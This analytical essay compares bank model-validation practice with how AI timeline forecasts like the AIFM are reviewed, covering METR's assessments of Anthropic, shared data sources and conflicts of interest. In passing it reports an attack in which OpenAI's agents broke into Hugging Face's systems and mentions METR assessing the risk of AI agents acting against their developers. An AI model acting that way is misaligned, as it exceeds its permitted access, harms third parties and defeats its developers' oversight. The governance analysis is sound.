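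JPMorgan's reviewers in 2012 worked in a separate group from the traders and had some of the necessary expertise, since they noticed that the spreadsheets were prone to error. Their clearest weakness was a lack of authority, because the traders' office could ignore their instruction to automate the spreadsheets.

Large banks usually divide the work among three groups. Developers build the model and share responsibility for its results with the staff who use it. Validators examine the model and report to a different executive, so that a lending manager who wants it approved does not set the validators' pay. Internal auditors check the validators' work. Under SR 26-2, auditors generally assess whether the bank's controls are rigorous and whether staff follow them, rather than testing the model again. An auditor at JPMorgan could have looked up what the reviewers had asked for and found that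 staff were still using the spreadsheets.

Under the 2026 guidance, the rigour of a review matters more than organisational structure, so a small bank can ask a developer from another team to review a model. The 2011 text already let developers do some of the validation work if someone independent then examined it.

### What an inventory and a validation report contain

An inventory is a bank's list of its models. Under SR 26-2, it need only contain enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. The 2011 text was more specific. An entry that followed it would give the home-loan model's purpose (predicting next year's defaults), its users (the phone line's manager and the finance department) and its restrictions (no loans to landlords). It would also list the data sources, any connected models, the developer, the validator, and the dates of the last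 and next validation.

The inventory is most useful when data that models rely on turn out to be wrong. If a statistics office corrects its house-price index, the bank can search the inventory for every model that uses the index.

A validation report records what the reviewers tested and where the model fails. For the home-loan model, it might state that predictions are accurate in ordinary years but too low (5% instead of 9%) when unemployment rises and house prices fall together. The reviewers might recommend holding extra capital until the developers fix this, and set a deadline. The 2011 text also called for a clear summary of the model's purpose, main assumptions and major limitations, which managers can read without the technical chapters.

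### Models from outside vendors

Banks buy some of their models, and a vendor may refuse to disclose its code or data. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still learn how the model works, how well it performs and what data the vendor used, and compare the model's output with what actually happened. In 2011 the regulators also wanted banks to obtain evidence from the vendor and plan for the product becoming unavailable. Sullivan & Cromwell note that SR 26-2 does not explicitly require such a plan.

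A bank can learn a lot about a closed model from its results. Suppose a vendor's credit score implies that each of 20,000 borrowers has a 2% chance of default, so about 400 should default, but 1,000 do. The bank knows without seeing any code that the score is wrong for its customers, but it doesn't know why, so it can't predict which group the score will misjudge next.

### Whether the practices work

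There is little public evidence that model validation prevents losses. Supervisors have expected all large American banks to validate their models, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar banks without validation. The public record is also biased towards failures, because losses that validators prevent go unreported, while a loss of more than $6 billion led to a Senate report.

The known failures support particular checks much more than they support inventories, committees and yearly reviews. Re-estimating the parameters of the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stress test would have halved its later errors, and rebuilding one formula would have exposed JPMorgan's spreadsheet mistake. The evidence for general guidance and regulatory approval is also weaker. The OCC published its advice on validation seven years before the mortgage crisis began, and in the Basel Committee's exercise, models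 that regulators had approved produced capital requirements that differed by up to a factor of three for the same portfolio.

A common complaint is that validation became paperwork. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year. Suppose a bank has 1,200 models and each review takes one person a week. The reviews would occupy about 26 people full time, and if only 60 of the models matter much, those 60 would get 5% of the effort. Reviewing the other 1,140 every four years would free 855 weeks a year, enough to give each important model about 14 more weeks.

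This reasoning fits the 2026 revision, which dropped the yearly review. The regulators attributed the changes partly to industry feedback, and Sullivan & Cromwell expect the changes to reduce compliance costs. But the regulators adopted the revision without a public comment period, so outsiders can't easily assess that feedback. Banks also have an interest in lighter rules, and their complaints don't establish that the reviews were useless.

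### Who reviews AI forecasts

AI forecasters often send drafts to readers who are among the people most likely to notice a subtle mistake. In her November article on Anthropic, Cotra thanks Ryan Greenblatt for help with the modelling and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks eight people, including Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Megan Kinniment of METR.

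They also belong to a small circle. Greenblatt wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy proposal, with the AIFM's builders, and his private estimate of uplift is one of the inputs to Kokotajlo's forecast. Nikola Jurkovic, who made the *AI 2027* timelines forecast with Lifland, contributed to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Such overlap is hard to avoid in a young field and is not improper. But a bank would not consider comments from a co-author or a supplier of data independent, and people who have discussed a subject together for years may no longer notice the assumptions they share.

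titotal was a more independent critic. At a hypothetical professional rate of $100 an hour, the $500 reward for the critique would cover only five hours' work. A bounty also works better for some faults than others. Authors can hardly deny that a graph is mislabelled, but they can reject the objection that nothing supports a 10% reduction in each doubling time, and then they owe nothing.

Open code lets anyone review a model but doesn't guarantee that anyone has. In July 2026 Kwa used Anthropic's figures on how much code its staff merge to argue that coding agents alone more than double the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. According to a note at the top of the analysis, Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had, and others at METR disagreed. A note like this takes a minute to write and gives readers a fair idea of how far to trust the result.

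No outside reviewer of a forecast has the third condition, standing. A bank's validator can withhold approval, but an outside critic can only try to persuade the forecast's authors. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of titotal's objections, but they could have ignored them all and left the forecast online.

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to bank validation. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February argument that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

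Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of Anthropic's report put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Without an outside reviewer, the public would not have learned how close to the threshold Anthropic was. But METR could only publish its disagreement and could not make Anthropic change the report.

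### Conflicts of interest

The people who build the AIFM also campaign for policies that short timelines make more urgent. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, proposals for regulating American AI development on 5 August, and its new forecast on 16 August. The forecast was late partly because of work on the other two. Someone who has publicly asked for a slowdown will find it harder to publish a forecast that makes one seem unnecessary. The campaigning does not establish bias, though, because people who honestly conclude that superintelligence is near have good reason to campaign.

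Anthropic chooses which internal data to release, as it did for *When AI builds itself*, and its interests could bias that choice in either direction. Evidence of fast progress may attract investors to its stock market listing, but it can also trigger obligations under its safety policy and strengthen the case for regulation.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment but used free access to Anthropic's AI, mostly to analyse data. A more serious concern is that METR needs a company's permission for its next investigation. METR has published unwelcome findings despite this dependence.

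Sceptics have conflicts of interest too. Someone who has argued for years that AI is overhyped would be embarrassed if advanced AI arrived early, and a company that opposes regulation has a reason to quote the latest forecast date. Donors can favour early or late forecasts. Banks disclose such conflicts and give the review to someone with different incentives. Forecasters could disclose their funders, investments and policy positions next to the forecast. Finding qualified reviewers with different incentives would be harder, because most experts already have a public view.

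### Documented uses and proven effects

How material the AIFM is depends on who uses it, and the clearest documented use of one of its forecasts is in the US Congress. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reprints the five-minute talk Kokotajlo gave to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He guessed that there was "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that AI companies would automate the whole research process. Lifland and colleagues later reported that the August AIFM, with his settings, gave the same probability for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by that date. In the talk, he presented the figure as a personal guess, without giving a range or mentioning the model.

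He made two recommendations. The first, much greater transparency from AI companies, would be reasonable even if the chance were 10%. The second was to move computing power away from research on AI itself, for example by cutting its share at OpenAI and Anthropic from about half to 10%. That would be costly, so the argument for it depends more on the date. Six weeks later Kokotajlo thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. If an inventory had listed the subcommittee as a user of the August forecast, someone checking it would have known to send the senators the new one.

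Nobody has shown that the forecast changed a decision. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The hearing followed a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Congress restricts AI research, that attack will explain the decision at least as well as any timeline model.

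Evidence for other uses is weaker:

- *Briefings.* The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named Cotra as a speaker at a meeting for senators on 16 September. That shows access to lawmakers, but she may not have used a timeline model at all.
- *Company policy.* In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It gave no published model for the date. Its safety threshold depends on the measured pace of progress, so no forecast determines when the company meets it.
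- *Grantmaking.* Cotra wrote her biological anchors report at a large grantmaker. To prove that the report had an effect there, someone would have to identify a grant that depended on its dates.
- *Government analysis.* The modellers changed the AIFM in August partly so that it could predict the effects of policies that limit computing power. An agency that used it to compare such policies would make it much more material.

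Company data can also reach lawmakers without passing through a forecasting model. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

A bank would probably classify the AIFM as material because of its purpose alone. Its developers use it to argue for a pause in a major industry, and validation would come too late if it waited for proof that the model had influenced Congress.

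### Shared data

The inventory of a single bank can reveal which models share an input. AI forecasters have no common inventory, but their publications contain enough information to start one:

| Shared source | Where forecasters use it | An error that would affect several results |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | *AI 2027* timelines forecast, AIFM, simple calendar trends | METR's tasks are unlike real research |
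| Epoch AI's computing data and capabilities index (ECI) | Tests of Cotra's and Davidson's inputs, AIFM's revenue method, Anthropic's version of the index | Developers tune their models to the benchmarks in the index |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | AIFM's uplift method, extrapolation of labour uplift to SAR | Staff increasingly overestimate AI's help |
| Anthropic's data on automated research | The AI Futures Project's and Todd's extrapolations | The company's definition of automation is too generous |
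| METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | Filtered AIFM runs, ECI extrapolation, Cotra's estimate of labour uplift | Anthropic's older scores are too low |

If METR's all-developer figure of 1.4x is right and AI's share of the acceleration is unchanged, correcting the last error lowers AI's speed-up from 1.7x to 1.3x. With equal roles for labour and chips, and before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, the required labour uplift falls from about 4.5x to 2.2x. Kokotajlo's August parameters implied a coding uplift of 2.5x by November, so the correction would remove most of the evidence that he had set uplift too low. The filtered AIFM and the ECI extrapolation would also give later dates for SAR.

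Forecasts can agree because they use the same data. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's calculation that Anthropic's research could be nearly automated by the end of 2027, which Todd said agreed with other methods. The AI Futures Project also got a date of late 2027 from Anthropic's automation data. Because the two results share a data source, they should count as one piece of evidence, however many people repeat them.

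Time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. On randomly selected work inside AI companies, the horizon appears to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If horizons double every four months, a 20-fold difference equals about 17 months of progress, and a two- or threefold difference equals about four to six months. If METR changed its tasks, every forecast that starts from its figure would shift in the same direction, unless the forecasters also changed the horizon they require. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

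Surveys have a similar problem. One commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected that questions about how much faster people work don't account for how AI changes the work they choose to do. An engineer might use AI to make ten charts that nobody would have made before, and truthfully report a large speed-up, even though the research is no faster. Another comment suggested that outside researchers write the questions and the companies run the survey. Asking the same questions at several companies would also make forecasts less dependent on Anthropic.

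### Redacted evidence

METR's November assessment resembles a vendor's closed model because its readers see the output but little of the evidence. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that might help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

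The amount of secrecy varies between assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions beyond what METR had noted. It assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers, which probably involves fewer commercial secrets than how a company speeds up its research. Companies can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey, and that METR did not review whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

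Outsiders can test METR's estimate of the pace the way a bank tests a vendor's credit score. For example, if a public index had been rising by 12 points a year and Anthropic's pace has doubled, its AI should gain about 12 points in six months instead of 6 points. Anyone can check this once the company releases the systems. Outsiders have no such test for the claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and the filtered AIFM runs depend on that claim.

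Mowshowitz endorses a journalist's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence. Congress has the standing that METR lacks, but it would need technical staff to interpret what it received. A second evaluator with the same access could provide that expertise, and it would be useful to know whether that evaluator also arrived at 80%.

The AIFM also has a smaller unpublished input, an evaluation by P-Zero Research. In August Lifland relied on it to raise his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than a median researcher's from 3.7-fold to 4-fold. A validator would mark both figures as unverified until the evaluation is published.

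### A limits record for the AIFM

Most of the AIFM's known limits are public, but they are spread over a year of posts, comments and footnotes. A one-page record would put them next to the forecast:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | August 2026. The filtered runs of November 2026 are provisional. |
| Purpose | To estimate when AC and SAR will arrive and how fast takeoff will be, and to let others test the forecasters' assumptions. |
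| Excluded uses | Quoting a median without the 10th and 90th percentiles; estimating the chance that AC is more than 40 years away; making an irreversible decision from this model alone. |
| Conditions | AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. |
| Inputs set by judgement | Current uplift and its growth; the uplift, time horizon or revenue at AC; the weight on each method; the growth of research taste; the step from research ability to general ability. |
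| Outside data | METR's time horizons, the ECI and Anthropic's surveys. Projections of computing power and staff date from December 2025. |
| Omitted factors | Automation of chip production and the wider economy, which would speed up takeoff; separate limits on training data, which could delay AC; unknown research steps that AI cannot speed up. |
| Known errors | The fastest settings gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7x speed-up that METR's November estimate implies. The cause is unknown. |
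| Overlays | Each forecaster's adjustment, with its size, reason and end date. |
| Review | Names of reviewers, their connections to the authors, what they tested, and objections the authors have not resolved. |
| Withdrawal | If a coding error moves a published median by more than six months, if two quarterly estimates of AI's speed-up in a row fall outside the model's 80% interval, or if six months pass without an update. |

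The thresholds in the last row are suggestions. If misses were independent, an accurate model would fail the test of two quarterly estimates about 4% of the time. METR's November estimate would count as the first miss, so a second miss in early 2027 would mean withdrawing the August version.

The authors would still have to enforce the record against themselves, when they might be defending the forecast. They could instead name an outside reviewer in the record and give that person the right to put a warning on the model's website without the authors' consent.
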